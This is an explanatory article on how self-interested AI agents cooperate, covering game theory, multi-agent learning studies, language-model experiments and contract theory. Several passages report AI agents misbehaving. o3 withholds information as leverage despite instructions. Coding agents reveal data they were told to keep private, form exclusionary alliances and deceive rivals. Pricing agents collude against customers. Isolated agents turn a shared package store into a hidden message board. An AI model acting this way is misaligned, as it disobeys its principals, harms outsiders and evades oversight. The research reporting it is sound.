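# Cooperation among self-interested AI agents through temporary contracts

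## Social dilemmas and misaligned incentives

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. When several agents with different goals act in the same environment, they can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Temporary contracts are one possible solution. One agent pays another to take a particular action, finish a job or accept direction for a while, and both return to their previous goals when the contract ends. The problem these contracts must solve is easiest to see in small games of a kind that game theorists have studied since 1950.

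A self-interested agent maximises its own reward, or the interest of whoever it acts for (its principal), and gives no weight to what other agents receive. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, such as a point for an apple or a euro for a sale. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Equilibria are predictions of the policies that self-interested agents will settle on, and those policies can lead to a poor outcome for every agent.

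Incentives are misaligned when the action that is best for one agent lowers what the others get. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with football. Teammates who care only about winning share the same aim, and their only problem is how to play well. If they also receive a bonus for each goal they score, a striker may shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If the rival manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player does best by scoring one, which ruins the team's result. This kind of misalignment is between agents, so two AI agents can each serve their own principals faithfully and still have badly misaligned incentives towards one another.

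### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried on two colleagues in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave the game its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. In the game, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the table below gives the row agent's reward, then the column agent's.

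| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 5, the reward for mutual cooperation R = 3, the punishment for mutual defection P = 1 and the sucker's payoff S = 0. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it gives the row agent a higher payoff whatever the column agent does. The column agent faces the same payoffs, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each agent then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Their combined payoff is 2 instead of 6, and the difference of 4 is the surplus that an agreement could create.

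Not every social dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four conditions for the general two-player case:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (here 3 > 1).
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited (3 > 0).
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 5).
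- T > R, or P > S, or both: each agent has some motive to defect.

The two motives are called greed (T > R, so an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator) and fear (P > S, so defecting protects it against a defector). These names refer only to the inequalities, not to emotions. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0 in the version that Leibo and colleagues give) has only greed, and an agent that expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. Stag Hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) has only fear, and an agent prefers to cooperate as long as it can count on the other to do so too.

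If agents defect only because they fear being exploited, a contract that guarantees the other side's cooperation is enough. If greed is also a motive, that guarantee makes things worse, because a partner who is certain to cooperate is ideal to exploit. The contract then has to change the payoff from defecting.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

A single choice between two actions is too simple to model most work well. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models choices made over many steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The prisoner's dilemma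 is a special case with only one state. In games with more states, each agent usually sees only the part of the world around it.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to find policies in such games. An agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have brought more reward. Many methods use an action value, Q(s,a), which is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, as Du and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps an estimate of Q(s,a) and after each step moves it a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that cooperates with probability p, the expected reward is 3p for cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) for defecting, so defecting is better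 by 1 + p for any p. A learner that tracks its own reward accurately will therefore learn to defect. A payment of 1 + p for cooperating would make the two actions equally good for it.

In a Markov game, a single step such as walking left doesn't count as cooperation or defection, so Leibo and colleagues apply those labels to whole policies. They take one set of policies that cooperate and another that defect, play them against each other from a given state, and enter the long-run payoffs in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the four conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Because cooperation comes in degrees, the researcher has to use some judgement in choosing a behavioural measure and setting the thresholds. Policies that fall between the thresholds belong to neither set.

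Cleanup is the most common example in this literature. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) placed five agents on a grid with an apple field and, some way off, a river. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1. Apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing when it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. To clean, an agent has to leave the field and fire a beam at the waste, which earns no reward. Agents can also fine one another, in which case the agent that fires loses 1 and the agent it hits loses 50.

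An agent gets more by staying among the apples while others clean, but if every agent stays, they all get zero. The motive for not cleaning is greed, since cleaning carries no negative reward and, leaving fines aside, a lone cleaner cannot end up with less than the zero that all receive when nobody cleans. Cleaning is also hard to learn because the apples it produces appear later, in another place, and often go to another agent, so the cleaner's estimate of Q for cleaning includes little of their value.

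A two-by-two table cannot represent a game with five agents, so Hughes and colleagues plot what one agent gets from cooperating and from defecting against the number of others who cooperate. For a game to count as a social dilemma, they require that universal cooperation beat both universal defection and being exploited, and that greed or fear hold somewhere along the curves. To check that Cleanup qualifies, they removed the cleaning ability from some agents, gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean, and compared the returns. They found that free-riding increased an individual agent's return but reduced the group's.

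The definition of a social dilemma in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) drops the condition about taking turns. This is sensible for Cleanup because, as the paper points out, the best outcome there has some agents cleaning while others eat apples. Only the eaters receive direct reward, so Cleanup is a natural setting for them to pay the cleaners.

### Three situations that call for different contracts

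In a symmetric dilemma such as the one in the table above, both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect, so neither has to subsidise the other. A contract only has to make defection unattractive to each of them. If it works, neither defects and no penalty is transferred.

In a conflict over a scarce resource, by contrast, agents may need a side payment to reach a deal, meaning a transfer from one agent to the other outside the payoffs of the game. Suppose two robots need the same charging point in the same hour. Using it is worth 10 to robot A and 4 to robot B, and without an agreement each gets it half the time. Their outside options, the payoffs they can expect with no deal, are then 5 and 2. Letting A have the charger every time raises the total from 7 to 10 but leaves B with nothing, so a self-interested B will refuse unless A pays it at least 2. A gains from the deal if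 it pays less than 5.

Unequal payoffs change the bargain between two agents only if the agents differ in how much they stand to gain or lose by changing course. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) states the dilemma conditions for each agent separately and calls a dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs differs between the agents. In one of its examples, a prisoner with an earlier conviction serves five extra years whatever happens. That prisoner still gains exactly one year from mutual silence and one year from betrayal, the same as the other prisoner, so a contract between them would look like one between prisoners with equal payoffs.

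Real cases mix the types. In Gathering, a game from *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), two agents collect apples, and each can temporarily knock the other out of play by hitting it twice with a beam. Hits earn nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The game is plainly a fight over a resource, and the paper reported that trained agents fire more as apples become scarce. But with equal agents on both sides, the measured payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma.

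Pure coordination problems need the simplest mechanisms. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two colleagues who want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. Each gets 3 if they meet at one of them and 0 if they pick different ones. Neither is tempted to cheat, so one can settle the matter by saying "I'm off to Eatery 2", and paying for a promise would waste money. Some coordination problems also involve a conflict of interest. If one partner prefers the opera and the other a prize fight, but both would rather go together than apart, they may well lose much of the gain from going together by arguing over the venue. A small payment to whoever gives way could settle that argument.

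### The commitment problem

Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma cannot secure cooperation just by promising it. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for a message that does not itself change payoffs or bind anyone. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" fails both tests. If the listener believed it and cooperated, the speaker would get 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. The speaker also wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the speaker plans to, so the message carries no information. Even a listener who believed it would do better to defect. This is the commitment problem, in which an agent cannot make a promise that others have reason to believe, even when all of them would be better off if it could.

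People cooperate somewhat more than the theory predicts. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money against changing partners. Without communication, they cooperated in 22% of choices. When one player in each pair could announce an intended move, the figure rose to 40%, and showing one player the partner's previous move had about the same effect. Farrell and Rabin interpret earlier experiments as showing that people behave as if mutual cooperation had its own psychological payoff, which makes the dilemma more like a Stag Hunt. A strictly self-interested agent has no such payoff, so communication that makes students more cooperative may not have the same effect on the agent.

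Repetition can sustain cooperation when talk cannot, because an agent that defects may lose future rewards. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that each agent follows the grim rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.8, cooperating earns 15 and defecting earns 9.

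Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the agents meet again, recognise each other and see what the other did. Even then, permanent defection remains an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not certain. The argument for cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is last. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not play that way over their hundred rounds. John Nash attributed this to people's inability to reason back through so many moves, a limitation that a program may not share.

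These conditions tend to fail in short-lived arrangements between agents, and hiring someone has the structure of the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in trade generally, each side does best by keeping its own goods and receiving the other's. If a job is worth 3 to the buyer, costs the worker 1, and is priced at 2, each gains 1 when both perform. A buyer who receives the work and withholds the money gains 3 and leaves the worker with −1. A worker who takes the money and does nothing gains 2, while the buyer loses 2. If neither performs, both get zero. Default is therefore the dominant strategy for each side, since it gives a better result whatever the other does.

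Having the worker go first does not help, because the buyer has no reason to pay once the job is done, and the worker can foresee this. Game theorists exclude such empty promises by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state the game might reach, including the state in which the work is finished. A promise to pay can be part of such an equilibrium only if something outside the two agents prevents or penalizes non-payment, such as an escrow account that already holds the money or a simulator that transfers the reward automatically.

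## What self-interested AI agents do without coordination rules

AI agents learn their policies by trial and error or from human text, so they may not reach the equilibria that game theory predicts. Researchers have tested this by putting agents with separate goals in a shared environment, giving them no way to enforce promises, and recording what they do.

### Learning agents

The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained in 2017 were tiny by today's standards. Each had its own neural network, by default with two hidden layers of 32 units, and learned from its own rewards by a form of Q-learning. It treated the other agent as part of the environment and did not reason about what that agent was learning.

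In Gathering, the apple game from the previous section, the researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of play after two hits. Trained agents fired more when apples were scarcer and when removals lasted longer. Aggression also protected an agent, which is why the game's payoffs include fear as well as greed. Two aggressive agents kept knocking each other out, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent paired with an aggressive one had none.

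The same researchers built Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase one prey. A wolf can catch the prey alone, but when either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The agents hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or widened the radius. They learned either to meet first and then hunt, or to find the prey and wait beside it for the partner.

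Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks being better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. Hitting a moving rival with a beam is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than chasing prey alone. Payoffs alone cannot explain the difference, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Greater capability can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, at least in agents of this kind.

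Patience did not help either, since agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. Under the grim rule, patient agents have the most to lose by defecting because their partner retaliates forever. In Gathering, however, a hit earns nothing at once and brings apples later, so an agent has to value later rewards to learn to fire at all.

Agents may also be unsure whether their interests conflict. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, using a game in which two agents hold 4 coins each. Each agent either keeps its coins or puts them in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it evenly, so each contributed coin returns f/2 to the agent that gave it. If f is above 2, an agent ends with more coins by contributing, whatever the other does. If f is between 1 and 2, contributing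 raises the total but leaves the contributor with fewer coins than keeping would, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At f = 1.5, for example, the agents end with 6 coins each if both contribute and 4 each if both keep. If only one contributes, it ends with 3 and the other with 7.

Ten learning agents played this game in random pairs, with f ranging from 0.5 to 3.5. They saw f exactly in some runs and with a random error in others. The error's standard deviation was 2, which is large for a range of 3. At f = 3.5, the error cut the contribution rate from 98% to 40%, although each agent would have gained by contributing. At f = 1.5, the rate fell from 78% to 16%. This second drop is harder to interpret, because self-interested agents should not have contributed at f = 1.5 anyway, and simpler Q-learning agents did not. Orzan and colleagues suggest that habits from the more cooperative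 games in training may have carried over.

Two remedies raised contributions under uncertainty. The first was a public reputation, which an agent earned by cooperating with agents in good standing and defecting against those in bad standing. Contributions rose to 65% at f = 3.5 and 33% at f = 1.5. The second was an internal reward equal to what the agent would get by playing against a copy of itself, which raised contributions to 78% and 45%. However, this reward made up nine-tenths of what each agent maximised, so the agents no longer had quite the goal they started with. They also contributed 31% of the time at f = 0.5, where contributing destroys value. A fixed payment for contributing would be less intrusive, since an unsure agent would know what it stands to earn and would keep its original goal.

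### Unprompted cooperation between language models

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a description of its situation and choose what to do. The model picks up tendencies from its training text and from later training to be helpful, so the agent may cooperate because of these tendencies rather than because it calculated that it would gain.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, looked for cooperation that developed gradually without prompting. They left any suggestion to cooperate out of the instructions, along with telltale phrases such as "price war". Most of their agents ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old.

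Their best evidence comes from a pricing game between two firms selling the same product, which lasted up to 1,200 rounds. The equilibrium price was 6, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was 8. Without communication, the firms settled at about 7 by round 400. When they could talk between rounds, they began raising prices after about 30 rounds and ended near 8. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices fell to between 7 and 8.

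No contract bound the firms, but they met hundreds of times and saw each other's past prices, and repetition can sustain cooperation under those conditions. Cooperation between agents is not always good for everyone else. The firms were colluding, and customers would have paid for it. A contract between two AI agents could also harm outsiders, because the surplus the agents share may come partly from people who are not party to it.

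The other two scenarios offer weaker support. When 100 simulated people had to escape from a room, all escaped within 50 rounds if they could talk, and an average of 99.8 people did if they could not. In a guessing game, 24 players chose increasingly similar numbers after discussion, which let more of them win, but the numbers chosen by agents running on Claude 3 Sonnet diverged again after the first round of discussion. Wu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

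### Help that costs nothing

Language-model agents can also fail to help one another even when they would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) distributed 100 pieces of information among ten copies of the same model. Each agent always had two open tasks, and each task required four particular pieces, many of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit and at no charge. Senders kept their own copies. A task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. In 20 rounds, a simple program completed 204 tasks by always requesting the pieces it needed, sending the pieces others requested and submitting finished tasks.

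This experiment tests whether a model follows an instruction to help when its own earnings don't depend on helping. An agent earns the same whether it sends a piece or withholds it, so T = R and P = S in the notation of the previous section. This is not a social dilemma, because neither greed nor fear gives an agent a reason to withhold, and a strictly self-interested agent would be indifferent.

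The researchers also automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system sends all the requests, a shortfall points to agents not answering them. When it answers every request, a shortfall points to agents not asking for what they need or not submitting finished work. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
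|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Three OpenAI models, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, did over 90% of the possible work when requests were answered automatically, which shows they were able to do the tasks, but under 20% when they had to answer requests themselves. o3's private reasoning suggests that it withheld information deliberately. It wrote about holding information back or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its recorded thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. Although the game had nothing to bargain over, one o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip".

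The case against o3-mini is less clear. When nothing was automated, it answered 94.6% of the requests it received, and its output fell by two-thirds when the system started sending requests on every agent's behalf. Perhaps it handled the extra messages badly. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is also limited. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance and a model's rank on a public leaderboard (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule one out. All eight were released in 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old.

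Small changes had a large effect on the agents' output. Telling GPT-5 mini the best policy (ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) roughly doubled its output. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to about 100. Hiding other agents' earnings helped some of the weaker models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

The bonus result matters most for contracts. The experimenters paid the bonus, but the agents receiving the information could have afforded it, since a $10,000 task needs at most four pieces, or $4,000 at $1,000 each. It is unclear whether an agent that already treats information as a bargaining chip would accept $1,000.

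### Coding agents that share one machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe et al., 2026) studied newer models in a more realistic job. Five coding agents, each working for itself, each had to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. They had 25 minutes per program and worked through up to four in a row. They could find out what a program did only by running it, and all five shared one machine for running anything, so when one agent used it, the others had to wait.

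The agents divided up the machine's time by a kind of auction. Each had a budget of 1,000 credits and declared which place in the queue it wanted, how many seconds it wanted, and how much it would pay. It then gave its reasons and could message other agents in private. Every agent then cast a ballot proposing an order, and a scheduler combined the ballots. The agents had some rules, since their instructions made bids the main criterion. But the rules did not specify how to break ties, and nothing enforced private promises.

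Without coordination rules, agents made their own deals. In one run, two agents running on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, tied, and one gave up the front of the queue in return for the other's promise to back it the next time they tied. They tied again in the next round, both bidding 350 credits for 240 seconds, and the agent that owed the favour ranked its partner first. An agent keeping such a deal explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

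This is a temporary contract without enforcement. One agent gave up its place in exchange for a future favour, and each kept working towards its own goal. The table shows the percentage of negotiation rounds in one task in which such behaviour appeared, as classified by three language models.

| Model | Returning favours | Forming alliances | Guarding reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
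|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025 and the other models from 2026. Only the four models at the top of the table regularly made deals that depended on who the partner was. The others mostly relied on textbook scheduling rules. GPT-5.6 Luna formed no partner-specific relationships at either of the two reasoning effort settings tested.

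In nearly every model, the most common norm was to let the shortest job go first, which reduces the average wait. Other norms favoured the agent with the nearest deadline or the one that joined the queue first. Some agents invented rules on the spot, such as breaking ties by the lower task number, and others later cited these as established practice. Agents sometimes gave way even when they had bid the most. In a GLM-5.2 run, the highest bidder gave up first place to an agent whose 175-second job left it 0.7 seconds to spare, and the bidder still had time to finish its own session on the machine.

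Agents can abuse such norms. They were instructed to keep their remaining time private, but in several of the published exchanges they disclosed it to gain priority, and the others had no way to check. An agent could probably have gained priority by inventing an emergency. Kumar and colleagues looked instead for a divide-and-conquer tactic, in which an agent tells two rivals inconsistent things so that they cannot coordinate. They found it in one model, GLM-5.2, in under 1% of rounds. Alliances that shut out an agent with an equally good claim were more common, at 2% of rounds for Opus 5, 3% for Kimi K3 and 6% for GLM-5.2.

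The standing deals depended on memory. Returned favours, alliances and appeals to reputation all fell to zero when GLM-5.3 agents could not remember earlier rounds. This fits the theory of repeated games.

Over a run, agents also moved from trading favours to bidding more, and the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3. This resembles how cooperation breaks down as a known last round approaches, but it may have another cause. The agents wrote a report on their mistakes after each task, and Kumar and colleagues think this encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not finished the job. No strategy had, because no agent of any model completed its first program.

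Deadlines and budgets also affected bidding. GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid more than twice as much as the others during the first task (101 credits against 46), but far less by the third (70 against 225), apparently because they judged the job hopeless. An agent with 500 extra credits won the front place in 45% of rounds while it had most of its budget left, but in 11% after spending most of it. GPT-5.6 Luna managed the same advantage much better, winning 84% and 53% of rounds, respectively.

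It is unknown whether any of this helped, because Kumar and colleagues did not compare the agents' arrangements with a central scheduler or show that agents with more elaborate norms got more work done.

### Whether prisoner's dilemma tests say anything about deployed agents

Many tests of cooperation between language models use the prisoner's dilemma, and there are good reasons to distrust them. The game appears throughout the text that models learn from, so a model may recognise it and repeat a familiar answer. It may also respond more to the wording of the prompt than to the payoffs, or detect that it is being tested. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* disguises the game to make it harder to recognise, for instance by presenting it as a choice between yellow and blue.

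The idea behind that 2026 paper is that a model which does not recognise the game will play more as people do. Wording does affect how models play. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds with the payoffs from the table in the previous section. When asked only for a move, three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated every time. They no longer did so when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", with the payoffs unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first also brought Llama-3-70B close to constant defection. These models date from 2024, but the problem may well extend beyond them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) treats the game's framing as something to vary and check, and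 compares a standard, a moralised and a risk-centred description of one payoff table.

Models still differ greatly in how often they cooperate when the game is hidden inside a realistic story. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action in 98% of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59%, Gemini 3 Pro in 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. These four models are about a year old. Another model checked samples of reasoning from ten of the 15 models tested and flagged signs of test awareness in only 0.34% of cases. However, a model's written reasoning may not show that it has recognised a test. The models also made each decision on someone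 else's behalf and received no reward.

Changing the story around a game can also change how much models cooperate without changing their ranking. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a game about contributing to a common pot as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions. The share of free-riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%, but o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. Both models date from 2024.

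So a cooperation rate from a prisoner's dilemma test is a poor predictor of how often a deployed agent will cooperate. It is better evidence that cooperation depends on the model and isn't guaranteed. The objection applies less to tests like SCARCE, because agents bargain there to get other work done. It still applies in part, since some GLM-5.3 agents with no time left wondered in their private reasoning whether the situation was a test.

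Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Kumar and colleagues cite a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on an incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. They invented markers such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

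## Subcontracting and employment as temporary arrangements

The coding agents that traded places in a queue exchanged favours but said little about what each favour was worth. Economists have studied more definite arrangements, in which one side pays the other and a contract states what the payment buys. In subcontracting, the payment buys a specified task or result, and in employment it buys the right to direct another agent's actions for a period.

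### Buying a task or buying direction

Herbert Simon built the first formal model of this choice in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which compares a sales contract with an employment contract. In a sales contract, the parties settle the action and the price in advance. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage, and the employer later chooses the action from a set both have agreed on. The employer can then adapt to events, but the worker signs without knowing which action the employer will choose.

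Let v(x,s) be the value of action x to the employer in circumstances s, and c(x) its cost to the worker. The wage only moves money between them, so whichever contract creates the larger expected surplus can leave both better off. In this simplified notation, employment is preferable when

E[v(x\*(s),s) − c(x\*(s))] > max E[v(x,s) − c(x)],

where the maximum is over actions fixed in advance and x\*(s) is the action the employer will pick from the agreed set once it knows s. A self-interested employer picks the action with the highest v and ignores c, because it has already agreed the wage.

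*Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) studies this trade-off in an experiment with three tasks and two equally likely states of the world.

| | Cost to worker | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 160 | 30 |
| Task 2 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Task 3 | 130 | 190 | 230 |

The best sales contract is for task 2, which creates a surplus of 40 in state 1 and 160 in state 2, or 100 on average. An employer that waits to see the state, then chooses task 1 in state 1 and task 2 in state 2, would create a surplus of 160 every time. But a self-interested employer will always demand task 3, which benefits it most and creates an average surplus of only 80. A worker with an outside option of zero will foresee this and ask for at least 130. The employer would then gain at most 80 on average, so it does better to buy task 2 for 40 and gain 100.

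The solution is to leave task 3 out of the agreed set, which works better here than a promise by the employer to use its authority well. Even an employer that cares nothing for the worker will then choose task 1 in state 1 and task 2 in state 2, giving a surplus of 160.

In the experiment, employers promised in 98.2% of their employment offers not to impose task 3. But when participants could not recognise one another from one round to the next, employers imposed it in about half of cases. Workers grew wary, and employment settled at about 40% of contracts. When participants could recognise one another, employment made up more than 80% of contracts, because an employer that abused its position could lose a good worker.

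That second result may not carry over to AI agents. Bartling and colleagues point out that purely self-interested players who know when the game ends should never agree to employment on these terms, even with fixed identities. Players kept cooperating partly because some employers were fair and others wanted to look fair. If an agent is hired once, for a short job, by an agent that doesn't care about fairness, the hired agent needs the limit written into the contract.

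Bartling and colleagues trace the question of whether to hire or buy to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 when a transaction is better done inside a firm than in a market. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a partner and negotiating each deal, and that a firm saves some of them by replacing many contracts with one. Running a firm also has costs, so bringing work inside is worthwhile only up to a point. By the same reasoning, an AI agent should buy when it can describe the job in advance and check the result. It should hire, even though buying is safer, when the right action changes so often that bargaining over each change would cost more than it gained.

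Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more power over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer. Bartling and colleagues reply that a grocer knows what the shopper wants before agreeing to the sale, whereas a worker may be given a burdensome order after accepting the wage. Their reply holds only if the worker cannot freely quit at that point. If an agent can quit at any step without losing anything, each order is just a new offer it may refuse, and Alchian and Demsetz are close to right.

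### The Contract Net protocol

Computer scientists first used contracts to divide work among machines that were all on the same side. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of processors, or nodes, with no central controller. A node with a task to hand out acts as the manager of that task, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. The roles last only as long as the task, and one node can be a manager in one contract and a contractor in another at the same time. A contract goes through four steps:

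1. The manager announces the task. Its message briefly describes the work, lists what a node must have to qualify, says what a bid should contain and gives a deadline.
2. Nodes bid. Each node ranks the announcements for which it qualifies and, once it is idle, bids on the one it likes best by describing its relevant abilities.
3. The manager awards the contract. It ranks the bids as they come in and can accept a satisfactory one before the deadline. The award message contains the details needed to start work.
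4. The contractor reports. It can send partial results along the way and sends a final report when it finishes.

Smith's main example is a network that maps road traffic. Nodes with computing power but no sensors act as managers and announce the task of collecting signals. Sensor nodes listen until just before the deadline and then bid to the nearest manager, since distance makes communication harder. Each manager in turn chooses bidders that give it different types of sensors spread across its area. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of its own subcontractors.

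This is subcontracting, since the award fixes the task, but there is no payment. In the traffic network, a node's bid lists its position and sensors but no price. Bids are binding, so a node that wins several contracts has to queue them all. But a manager can cancel a contract at any time without owing anything for work already done. It does this with a termination message, which also ends any subcontracts.

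Only nodes that share a goal would accept such terms. A self-interested node might exaggerate its abilities, do the job badly or not bid at all. The protocol matches tasks to agents efficiently, but any market where language-model agents hire one another must also give them a reason to do the work.

### Paying self-interested contractors

In *Agents Contracting Tasks in Non-Collaborative Environments*, Kraus (1993) considers two rewards that a selfish agent could offer another agent that does not share its goal: help with a future task, or money. Future help is barter, and the agent that needs help today may have nothing that its helper will ever want. Money avoids this problem because the helper can spend it elsewhere. Kraus assumes that the manager pays after the work is done, which brings back the commitment problem. For a one-off deal, Kraus suggests outside enforcement, for instance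 by making the manager's owner responsible for its debts.

The running example is set on Mars, where a US robot wants a German robot to dig for minerals. If the US robot could watch the digging, it would pay for the effort it wanted. If it cannot watch, but each level of effort always produces the same known result, it can pay for the result instead. The German robot can choose low, medium or high effort (e = 1, 2 or 3). Its utility from a payment r is 17 − 10/r − 2e if it takes the job and 10 if it refuses, so it needs at least 2 for low effort, 3⅓ for medium effort and 10 for high effort. Medium effort leaves the US robot with the most, so it offers 3⅓ for the result that medium effort produces and nothing otherwise.

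Payment by result is harder to design when luck also affects the result. In another of Kraus's examples, the dig turns out to be worth either 8 or 10 to the manager. High effort costs the contractor 2 and makes the dig worth 10 with probability 7/8. Low effort costs 1 and lowers that probability to 1/4. The contractor can get 1 by doing something else.

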